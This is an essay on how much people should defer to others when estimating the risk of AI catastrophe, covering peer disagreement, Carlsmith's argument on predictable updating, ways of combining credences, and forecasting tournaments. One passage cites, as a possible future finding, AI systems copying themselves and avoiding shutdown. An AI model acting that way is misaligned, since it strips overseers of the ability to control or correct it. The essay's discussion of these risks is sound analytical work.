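Philosophers have not settled how much a peer's disagreement should change one's beliefs. The equal weight view holds that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that anyone who holds this view must lose confidence in it, because some of her peers reject it. Christensen, who defends a similar view, joked in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was probably a bit more confident in it than it allowed. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, conciliationism, as this family of views is called, has drawn mostly negative attention since the early papers on it. But the dispute is about peers, and very few people would call a poll respondent the peer of a specialist on her own subject.

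### How much a second reader should count

Suppose a researcher examines an argument that training will give advanced AI dangerous goals, and judges it unsound. She judges such arguments correctly 80% of the time, whether they are sound or unsound, and before reading this one she thought the two equally likely. She should now think there is a 20% chance that it is sound, or odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose a researcher's own impression is that an argument has a 20% chance of being sound. An equally reliable reader, working independently, then judges it sound. He would say so 80% of the time if the argument is sound and 20% of the time if it is not, so his verdict multiplies her odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, and she should now put the chance at 50%. She can still tell colleagues that her own impression was 20%, but she shouldn't act on it.

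If the second reader is right only 55% of the time, his verdict multiplies the odds by 55/45, or about 1.22, and she ends at about 23%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Over 100 arguments, she and this reader would disagree on about 47. She would be right on about 36 of those and he on about 11, so when they disagree she has a 77% chance of being right. Elga tells her to use this figure, which is the chance, judged before she thinks the argument through, that she would be right if they disagreed.

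| Second reader, who judges the argument sound | Chance that it is sound | Her estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Right 55% of the time | about 23% | just under 11% |
| Right 80% of the time | 50% | 17.5% |

The last column assumes she would put AI risk at 30% if the argument is sound and at 5% if it is not. One careful colleague moves her estimate by 7.5 percentage points, and the weaker reader moves it by less than one.

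If seven less reliable readers independently judged the argument sound, they would change her belief about as much as the careful colleague did. So a crowd could in principle overturn an expert's judgment, but only if its members had read the argument and judged it separately, and few of the people who worry about AI have done that.

### Worriers and sceptics

People at both ends of the debate have trusted their own models over the opinion around them. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky asks when someone can reasonably believe they have noticed something society has missed. An amateur shouldn't expect to spot underpriced shares in a large company, because professionals would already have bought them and pushed up the price. Few other institutions correct their mistakes this way. The person who makes a bad decision may not suffer from it, and those who know better may be unable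 to prove it. Sometimes everyone is stuck with a bad practice because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

One of his main examples is the Bank of Japan. He concluded from reading economics bloggers that its monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. After new leadership adopted the policies he favoured, he cited real growth of 2.3%, following what he described as a falling trend, as a sign that he had been right. Japan's real output had already grown in 2010 and 2012, which weakens this evidence. He also did not rely on his own model alone, because he chose between groups of economists according to whose arguments he found better.

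The book's reasoning implied that public silence about AI risk should not reassure anyone. In 2017, hardly any journalist or minister stood to gain from being right about a catastrophe decades away. That was still largely true in September 2026, when they were talking about it constantly. Anyone worried about AI risk who blamed the earlier silence on bad incentives therefore has to explain which incentives have improved before treating the later alarm as evidence for their view.

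The forecaster Nuño Sempere relied on his own judgement to reach a more sceptical view. In a January 2023 essay, he explained why estimates as high as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070 made him uneasy. He thought social pressure in communities that discussed AI risk made it easier to accept the danger than to doubt it. He distrusted long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts, and suspected that people had worked harder to find and spread arguments for the danger than arguments against it. He still considered AI risk important, and objected mainly to near certainty.

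If Sempere is right about who looks for arguments, a researcher can examine every argument in circulation and still have a biased sample. Doubts that nobody has yet put into words may therefore deserve some weight. The sample could also be skewed towards reassurance, since AI companies can pay people to look for reassuring arguments. Social pressure can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. If Sempere's friends accepted AI risk partly to fit in, their agreement was poor evidence for it, but that doesn't affect whether the arguments they repeated were sound.

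### Is the researcher an expert on catastrophe?

So far we have assumed that the researcher is right about such arguments 80% of the time, but nobody has measured this. Engineers who build AI systems quickly learn whether a training run worked, but they have had no such feedback on predictions about human extinction. Someone can understand neural networks very well without being especially good at estimating the probability of an event that has never happened and that depends partly on what governments do.

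Experts in other fields have forecast poorly even where feedback was available. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He reported in 2005 that the experts did, on average, little better than well-informed amateurs and worse than simple statistical rules. The experts the media consulted most tended to do worse than the others.

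AI researchers have also given inconsistent forecasts about their own field. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should have been close. People whose answers depend this much on wording probably don't have a precise idea of the chance of catastrophe.

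This is a serious objection to relying on one's own model, but it doesn't make anyone else's opinion better informed. Suppose the researcher is right about such arguments only 60% of the time. When she rejects one, there is still a 40% chance that it is sound, and disagreement from the reader who is right 55% of the time raises that chance to 45%. The objection should make her much less sure of herself, but his disagreement still moves her by only five points.

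The objection also applies more strongly to some parts of her estimate than to others. Her training helps most with estimating the chance that advanced AI is disposed to escape control, because she can check claims about how models behave. She is an amateur at estimating the chance that society fails to prevent the catastrophe, and a political scientist or a retired government minister may well judge that better than she does. She can have good reason to ignore the public's fear of AI as evidence about how models behave while still using it to predict how governments will act.

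## The case that foreseeable attention should change nothing

A researcher who can use public fear to predict what governments will do might also have predicted the fear. By 2023, anyone who expected AI to keep improving could guess that more people would come to worry about it. If she already expected an alarm like September's, its arrival seems to give her no reason to change her mind.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made an argument of this kind in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), published in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He described people who tried each new model, found it impressive and became much more worried about catastrophe. That makes sense for someone who hadn't expected AI to get so good so soon, but someone who had expected it should have been worried already. Carlsmith accepted that other people's worry can be evidence, and he listed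 experts signing letters and quitting their jobs among the things that might reasonably change a person's mind if she hadn't expected them.

### Belief and gut feeling

When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but the danger still didn't feel real to him. He asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how he should imagine an AI killing people, and was told "whirling knives". For some time he thought his lack of fear might mean the arguments were wrong, since gut feelings can reflect something that explicit reasoning misses.

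Carlsmith came to trust the feeling less after noticing what changed it. In April 2023 researchers published a paper about 25 artificial agents that lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. When he looked at the picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said that someone was very likely to build such a thing, and a friend had told him so months before. Similarly, he knew language models were improving fast, but using one still shook him.

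A researcher who has said for years that world leaders will one day hold urgent meetings about AI may still feel a jolt when she sees Altman and Amodei at the Security Council on a front page. If she learned nothing from the meeting that she hadn't expected, the jolt shows only that she hadn't imagined it vividly, and her estimate of AI risk should stay the same.

### Why a change of mind can be predictable

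People sometimes think that a rational person can never predict which way she will change her mind. Carlsmith explains why this is wrong with the example of a person who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise. But it can rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99:

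0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

A researcher can predict which way her estimate of AI risk will probably move, but conservation of expected evidence requires the average change to be zero. If she expected her estimate to be higher on average later, she would have a reason to raise it now.

Carlsmith's main example is about a future model, which he called GPT-6. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that the model will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be

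0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

She will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that her estimate will rise from 42% to 50%. The 20% chance that it will fall to 10% exactly offsets the expected rise.

The mistake Carlsmith has in mind comes from basing an estimate on how afraid one feels before the model exists. At that point the same person feels hardly any fear, and if asked for an estimate, she says 10%. Even if she works through the two cases, she may guess that a scary smart model would raise her estimate only to 20%, which makes her overall estimate 18%. Then the model arrives and she finds herself at 50%. She had the evidence to estimate 42% beforehand, but she misjudged how she would respond to the model.

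In principle, this could cost her money. Suppose she agrees beforehand that if the model turns out to be scary smart, she will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her by then, so this looks like a good deal. When the time comes she values it at $50 and still has to part with it for $30. (Carlsmith leaves aside how anyone would collect.)

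Carlsmith had made the same mistake himself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5%. The first claim, which he put at 65%, was that people would be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. His 5% therefore implied that if such systems existed, the chance of catastrophe would be only 5/65, or about 8%.

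He expected to be much more frightened than that if he faced billions of such machines. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he left the 65% unchanged, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, given such systems, was then above 15%.

### How far a credence can rise

The same rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. According to Carlsmith, a person should never think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that her credence will rise *x*-fold. Suppose someone with a credence of 2% thinks she has a 60% chance of reaching 4%. Even if every other outcome would take her to zero, her expected credence is 0.6 × 4%, or 2.4%, which is more than her current 2%.

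So someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. The limit is stricter for very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called this too generous. Anyone who shares that number and then reaches 1% after seeing an impressive new model should have given this at most a one in 50,000 chance beforehand. The limit applies to pessimists as well. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

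The limit can also be stated for a particular event, such as a wave of attention. The researcher's credence after the wave is the probability that both the wave and the catastrophe happen, divided by the probability of the wave. The first of these can't be larger than her present credence, so

new credence ≤ present credence ÷ probability of the wave.

For a researcher at 10%, this gives the following ceilings.

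| How likely she thought the wave was | Highest her estimate can go when it comes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 95% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 33% |

Her probability of catastrophe reaches these ceilings only if she had thought the wave was certain to come in a world heading for catastrophe, so it will usually rise by less. It can rise to 18%, as it did earlier with a likelihood ratio of 2, only if she had thought the wave was at most 55% likely overall.

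Strictly speaking, foreseeable attention should leave her estimate of the risk unchanged only if she was certain the attention would come. If she thought it 80% likely, it can raise her estimate by up to 2.5 percentage points.

### Waiting for experts, journals or governments

Many sceptics say they will take AI risk seriously once respectable people do. Carlsmith imagines one who complains that the argument hasn't passed proper peer review and keeps her estimate of the risk below one in a thousand until she sees a paper in *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next five or ten years, and that it would raise her estimate above 1%, then her estimate should already be above 10% of 1%, which is one in a thousand.

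Others had said they would keep their probability below 1% until experts were worried. By May 2023 many experts were, and Carlsmith asked how unlikely these people had thought that would be. He also asked whether it was so hard to imagine even more experts agreeing later. Three weeks after he wrote this, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI.

Official attention works the same way. Suppose someone puts AI risk at 1%. She would move to 5% if governments took up the subject, and she thinks this is 30% likely. Her present credence should be

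0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × (her credence if governments don't take it up).

The first part alone is 1.5%, so her estimate today should be at least that, even if continued silence from governments would convince her that there was no danger at all. If silence would leave her at 1%, her estimate today should be 2.2%.

She could instead decide that government interest is less likely than she thought, but to stay at 1% she would have to put its probability at 20% or lower. Or she could decide that government interest would raise her estimate less. If she keeps both the 1% and the 30%, and silence would lower her estimate to 0.6%, then government interest can raise it only to about 1.9%.

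Suppose she corrects her estimate to 2.2%, and governments then take up the subject, as they did in September 2026. Her estimate still rises to 5%, because she had thought their interest fairly unlikely and so couldn't account for all of its effect in advance. But she has avoided the larger jump from 1%, part of which she should have made earlier.

### The river

A sceptic who is right should usually expect to become more confident over time. Carlsmith gives the example of an atheist scientist who thinks there is a tiny chance that God will appear to her in a tower of flames. Each day this doesn't happen should make her slightly more confident in her atheism. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect most new evidence to reassure her. If she grows more worried year after year, she may have been underestimating the danger.

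But there are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits Katja Grace of AI Impacts with examples. A woman in a boat thinks it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles down the river. She thinks a waterfall there would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after the first mile will say so. She is therefore 80% confident that she will pass that point without seeing a sign, which would raise her estimate to 10%. So she can predict that she will probably become more worried about something that she rightly thinks probably won't happen. Her worry will disappear if the waterfall turns out to be small.

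Some sceptical views of AI are like this. A person may think that advanced AI will probably arrive, that it will probably be safe, and that nobody will be able to rule out disaster until it is here. That person should worry a little more each year that progress doesn't stall. The same applies to the researcher's 10%, which includes an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives in the period she has in mind. If September's news convinced her only that it will certainly arrive in that period, her estimate would rise to 12.5%.

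Foreseeable attention can't justify a large change in beliefs about AI risk. Suppose a woman in a boat says she believes there is a waterfall downstream. If her estimate of her chance of dying jumps to 50% when she passes the one-mile point, she has either seen something alarming that she didn't expect or never really believed in the waterfall.

It also matters that she can't hear how big the waterfall is, because if she could, a quiet river should reassure her. Carlsmith thinks that AI will provide at least some clues in advance, and he criticises people on the worried side who count them selectively. In 2018 he overheard one of them say offhand that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort.

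### Was the attention foreseeable?

Few people wrote down how much attention they expected AI risk to get. The blogger Scott Alexander did in 2018, giving a 50% chance that AI risk would be more widely accepted five years later, a 40% chance that acceptance would be about the same and a 10% chance that it would be lower. In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), he judged that "more" was correct, although he thought AI safety took up at most very slightly more of the public imagination than before. He made that judgment in February 2023, the month before the open letter calling for a pause came out.

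So a well-informed observer in 2018 thought acceptance was about as likely as not to grow, and didn't predict a rush of publicity. In the same post, Alexander forecast more of a movement to restrict AI by 2028, but gave a 60% chance that it would still be a smaller political issue than abortion. Carlsmith and a colleague had gone further some years before 2023, with a simple model of AI progress that included a "wake-up", the point at which the world would start to take AI seriously. People who expected a wake-up could hardly claim to be surprised by a wave of attention, though they couldn't have known which month it would come.

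Two months before the alarm, forecasters already expected public concern about AI and technology to grow sharply. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) asks how many will call AI or computer technology the country's most important problem in January 2028. The estimate was 19.3% in August 2025 and 11.7% in July 2026. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans that July to name the most important problem, fewer than 0.5% named technology. Forecasters therefore expected this share to grow more than twentyfold within eighteen months.

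Gallup's *Most important problem* shows technology at 1% in the two readings after July. Gallup tends to interview people early in the month, so the later reading may have missed most of September's news. Even so, these readings are lower than a researcher who expected voters to care deeply by now would have predicted, and that is a small surprise to take into account.

Whether the attention was foreseeable therefore depends on the kind of attention and the date. In 2023, it would have been reasonable to think that a large wave of press and official interest was likely within ten years, but much harder to defend a high probability that it would come in September 2026. The date can matter even to someone who was certain that a wave would come. Suppose she thought it was 60% likely to arrive by the end of 2026 if the catastrophe is coming, because dangerous systems would cause incidents sooner,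 and 40% likely if it is not. Its arrival by then would raise her probability of catastrophe from 10% to about 14%.

A big change of mind is reasonable after a real surprise. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that even in hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted the recent progress. When he saw the evidence, he "updated, hard" and took a position at OpenAI. He was surprised by what AI could do, whereas someone who had already accepted that AI would improve this much had less reason to be surprised when other people noticed.

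### People who never worked out their views

All these limits assume that a person has a definite credence now and some idea of what she would think in various possible futures. Few people do. Carlsmith makes fun of applying the limits too eagerly with a dialogue about the chance that the next president will be a potato. Pressed for a number, one speaker says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. The other objects that she should have thought such a large increase almost impossible. But she had only replaced a made-up number with a better one, without receiving any evidence about potatoes.

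A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone has probabilities for all their beliefs in every future. He added that people can turn down suspicious bets, and that a later self sends no information back, so the present self has to do all the reasoning. He is right about the last point, but the exercise can still be useful. Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate without any news from the future. He asked himself what he would think if the machines existed, and found that the answer didn't fit his published estimate.

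A contributor to *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* suggested that a reasoner with limited computing power can correct only the patterns it can detect in its beliefs, so more complicated ones will persist. That seems a sensible standard for people too, since nobody can be expected to foresee every way her opinions might drift. But a researcher who has published an estimate should notice a pattern as simple as "governments will discuss this sooner or later, and then I'll take it seriously." A newspaper reader who had never considered AI risk and arrives at 5% in September 2026 is forming her first opinion, so it can't be inconsistent with an earlier one.

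Carlsmith also warns against sticking to a bad estimate for the sake of consistency. He more than doubled his estimate of 5%, a change that his own rule says he should have considered less than 50% likely beforehand. He writes that the evidence may have justified the change, or that he may simply have been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops".

This exemption could leave the rule with no effect, since anyone who wants to follow the crowd can say her old estimate was a mistake. She should ask whether the same arguments would have changed her mind in 2024, when hardly anyone around her was alarmed. If they would have, she is correcting an error. Otherwise she is responding to the attention, and should ask how likely she had thought that attention was.

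### When the later self is more frightened

Carlsmith's method requires a person to trust what she will think later. Philosophers have a formal version of this, the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984:

P(catastrophe | my later credence will be *r*) = *r*

Carlsmith accepts that this sometimes fails. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate at home because of that. With AI, he is more inclined to trust his later self, who will have seen more. He also thinks some things are easier to grasp up close, as a soldier at the front understands what a casualty means better than a journalist who has the right number of them.

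The soldier can tell us how terrible a war is, but not necessarily who will win it. An estimate of AI risk is a probability, so it is more like the journalist's number than the soldier's experience. Seeing the danger up close might rightly make the researcher care more about preventing it without making her think it more likely.

Closeness can also make people too calm. Carlsmith describes someone who has long feared machines that can plan. When a machine does plan, he is in his usual apartment with his usual back pain, and he concludes that this can't be the frightening thing he had in mind. Still, Carlsmith thinks anyone who would defer to a more frightened later self must also be willing to defer to a calmer one.

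Fear that comes from public alarm seems more like the phobia than the soldier's knowledge. By the end of September 2026, the researcher has spent weeks among anxious colleagues and frightening headlines, but has learned little about how models behave since August. Before she defers to her future self after such a month, she can ask what facts she will know then that she doesn't know now.

The sceptic at 1% can ask this too. She expects to feel that the risk is 5% if governments take up the subject, but she may decide on reflection that what she would have learned by then justifies only 2%. She can then consistently stay at 1%, because 0.3 × 2% is 0.6%, which is less than 1%. But if the governments meet, she can go no higher than 2%, however frightened she feels.

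## The case for keeping two estimates

A researcher can take other people's opinions into account and still keep track of her own by making two estimates. Her independent impression is the credence she reaches from the arguments and data, leaving out what others believe. Her all-things-considered belief is the credence she reaches when she also counts their views. People who recommend this think she should tell others her independent impression but act on her all-things-considered belief.

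September's headlines should then leave her independent impression where it was in August, unless the coverage contained a fact or an argument that was new to her. Her all-things-considered belief might still rise, for instance because she read that a scientist she trusts had become more worried.

She needn't form her independent impression in isolation. If a colleague's argument convinces her, it becomes part of her impression.

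### Telling people where a number comes from

Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote a date for the arrival of advanced AI had worked it out themselves. He worried that people might be adjusting to each other's dates as if they were independent, when all the dates came from the same ten or so people. He thought the same could be true of estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

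People in this position hold their views too firmly because they think they have more evidence than they do. A community can think it has more or less settled a question because its members keep hearing the same answer. Clarke also expected small groups who talk mostly to each other to converge for no good reason. Deferring well is hard, so people who never describe how they do it are unlikely to notice that they do it badly.

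Suppose one researcher has an impression of 20% and nine others each have an impression of 5%. The nine hear about the 20%, move halfway towards it and report 12.5%. An outsider who averages the ten reports gets about 13%, but would have got 6.5% if all ten had reported their own impressions. More than half of the outsider's estimate comes from the worried researcher, and the outsider also sees far more agreement than there is.

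Clarke's remedy is for people to say where their numbers come from. In one of his sample answers, someone spent half an hour putting her own numbers into a well-known forecasting model, got a median of 2030, and doesn't know whether she accepts the model's assumptions. Another person defers to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who seems to have thought about it most. A third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to. Clarke also suggests that anyone who asks someone for a date should ask how they arrived at it.

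The two estimates are hard to keep apart. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that they "bleed into each other over time". Another pointed out that someone who hears a respected person give technical reasons for a date may believe that the reasons persuaded her when she was actually deferring to him. A researcher can partly protect herself by writing down her impression before she asks anyone else. By October 2026 it was too late to do this for September's news, and someone who had never recorded an estimate would have had to reconstruct what she thought in August.

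### Combining the numbers

Suppose her independent impression is 5%, and a peer who is just as good a judge reports an impression of 20%. One way to combine them is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended in a 2021 essay. Her odds are 1 to 19 and his are 1 to 4, so

combined odds = √(1/19 × 1/4) = √(1/76) ≈ 1/8.7,

which is a probability of about 10%. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 12.5%.

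An advantage of the geometric mean is that the two of them get the same result whether they combine their estimates before or after seeing new evidence. If the evidence doubles the odds for both, that result is 18.7%. With an ordinary average, they get 22.2% if they average first and 21.4% if they average afterwards.

The method assumes that the two estimates are equally reliable. A researcher who trusts one more than the other can give it a larger weight. The method also treats agreement as uninformative, because if two people both say 10%, their combined estimate is still 10%, even if they used separate evidence.

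A commenter on Clarke's post suggested multiplying the odds instead, which gives 1 to 76, or about 1.3%. That is lower than either estimate, but it is right if both people started at 50% and then saw entirely separate evidence, because each has then found strong evidence against a catastrophe. If they both started at 2%, each has found evidence for a catastrophe, and their combined estimate should be about 39%.

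| How she combines 5% and 20% | Result | What she assumes about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds | 10% | Mostly shared |
| Average of the probabilities | 12.5% | Mostly shared |
| Multiplied odds, both started at 50% | 1.3% | Entirely separate |
| Multiplied odds, both started at 2% | 39% | Entirely separate |

So taking the peer's view into account can put her anywhere from about 1% to 39%, and she can't choose sensibly within that range without asking him what evidence he has seen and what probability he started with. With AI risk, the second question may be harder to answer, because hardly anyone can say what they would have believed before hearing any of the arguments.

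With the geometric mean, one person who is nearly certain can also overwhelm a moderate estimate. If her impression is 20% and a peer says one in five million, she ends at about 0.02%, while the ordinary average would leave her at 10%. She should therefore be fairly sure that he means his number before she combines it with hers this way.

### When everyone defers

Even if deferring makes each person's belief more accurate, it may be bad for a field. The best-known argument for this comes from computer models that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010. The models can be illustrated with a group of doctors who have an established treatment, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each doctor starts with a randomly chosen credence that the new treatment is better. In every round, she gives her patients whichever treatment she favours,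 then updates by Bayes' rule on her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with.

A doctor who uses the old treatment learns nothing about the new one. If the new treatment happens to do badly in the early rounds and every doctor hears about it, they may all give it up, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. When the doctors form a ring, in which each hears only from two neighbours, the bad results spread slowly, and some doctors are still trying the new treatment when its results improve. Zollman found that the ring settled on the better treatment more often than a group in which everyone heard from everyone, although it took longer.

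Zollman compared this to the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria, but in 1954 a large study found none in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. In his 2010 paper, Zollman showed that stubborn scientists can keep an unpopular idea alive even when everyone communicates. But scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected disagreed for so long that they failed to reach the truth.

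Later work suggests the result is much less general. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 with a wider range of settings. They found that less communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, few trials in each round and two options that were nearly equally good. In easier cases, a well-connected group was about as reliable and reached a conclusion faster. In a different model by AnneMarie Borg and colleagues, where scientists exchange arguments, well-connected groups generally did better.

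AI safety research may be one of the hard cases, since data are scarce and it can take years to learn whether an approach works. Zollman's models therefore give some support to having researchers pursue different approaches. But the doctors in his models share results and never defer to each other's opinions, so the models don't show that anyone should ignore her colleagues when estimating the risk.

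If all researchers defer to each other and choose their projects by the resulting estimate, they may all choose the same project, which is a problem for the advice to act on an all-things-considered belief. It seems better for a researcher to let her independent impression guide what she investigates. If she thinks a neglected approach is promising, she can work on it while admitting that most of her colleagues are probably right to doubt it. Clarke also thought people should be doing serious work under various assumptions about timelines.

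The opposite is true of some other decisions. Suppose ten researchers have each discovered the same way to make AI models help criminals. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each has a 10% chance of misjudging this. If their mistakes are independent and each acts on her own impression, the chance that at least one will publish is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this problem to an auction, in which the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most. A sensible bidder lowers her bid for that reason. Similarly, a researcher who finds that she alone favours publishing should take the others' restraint as evidence that she has made a mistake.

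### Whom to defer to

A researcher forming an all-things-considered belief has to decide whose estimates count. Many people concerned about AI risk have deferred to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has probably thought about it longer than anyone else and who by 2022 considered extinction almost certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other clever person who had spent a lot of time on the subject.

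Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using a crucial insight to write a program that would improve itself with little computing power. AI companies have since made progress by using enormous amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky also recalled giving catastrophe a probability of around 50% at a time when, in Garfinkel's view, the published arguments still had important gaps.

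Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples, and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He also noted that Hanson had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end. The list still suggests that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic, overconfident forecasts, which matters a good deal when choosing between a 5% and a 99% risk of extinction.

In the replies, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided bold claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and still give his outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually accurate probabilities.

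Their approaches may differ less than they seem to. A researcher with an impression of 5% who gave equal weight to someone at 99% would end at about 70%, using the geometric mean of odds. If she gives him only a tenth of the weight, she ends at about 10%. If she corrects for overconfidence by treating his 99% as 60%, and gives him 30% of the weight, she ends at about 13%. The weights are invented, but either approach would keep her far below 70%.

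Ngo also pointed out that comparing track records can mislead, because some people publicly state their independent impressions while others state what they believe after taking everyone's views into account. The second group will look better calibrated even if they have contributed nothing of their own. If everyone then defers to that group, they are deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Clarke's labels would help by letting readers compare people's independent impressions with each other.

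Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo paid too little attention to probabilities, which matter a lot for decisions. Anyone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. Someone who puts the risk below 50% should discount the same work by less than half. Ngo's answer was to give each outlook a share of influence over decisions, a bit like parties in a parliament, instead of averaging probabilities question by question. Yudkowsky's outlook might then determine part of what new researchers read, without moving all the money for pandemic prevention to AI. Ngo conceded that nobody knows how negotiations between outlooks should work in general.

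Garfinkel also mentions using the average view of clever people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He thinks this is better than relying on one famous person but still flawed, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend that time.

### What happens when people exchange reasons

If experts could talk until they agreed, a researcher wouldn't have to choose among them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tested whether they could in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

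According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected experts and superforecasters to converge on good predictions, but for most of the risks they did not. After months of discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

How accurate the experts and superforecasters have been so far does little to settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Even if one group had clearly done better, that would have shown only that it was better at predicting events a few years away.

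In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive version, later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls as they forecast the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

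| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. When the question covered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

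The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might bring the two sides together. One of the best they found was independent testers discovering dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take more notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They apparently took this as a sign that society was more likely to deal with the danger. Participants in both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The organisers think this is mostly because a trusted peer's change of mind would suggest that surprising new information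 had come out.

If participants had weighted the opposing group equally with their own, the geometric mean of odds would have moved both groups to about 1.8%. Neither group came close. Participants may have been reporting something nearer to their independent impressions, or may not have considered their opponents equally good judges. The organisers had also picked people who strongly disagreed, so a less divided group might have converged more. In other fields, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

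An outsider who wants one number from the study therefore has to choose how to combine the final medians. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%, and the ordinary average gives about 10%. This choice affects the answer much more than the eight weeks of discussion did.

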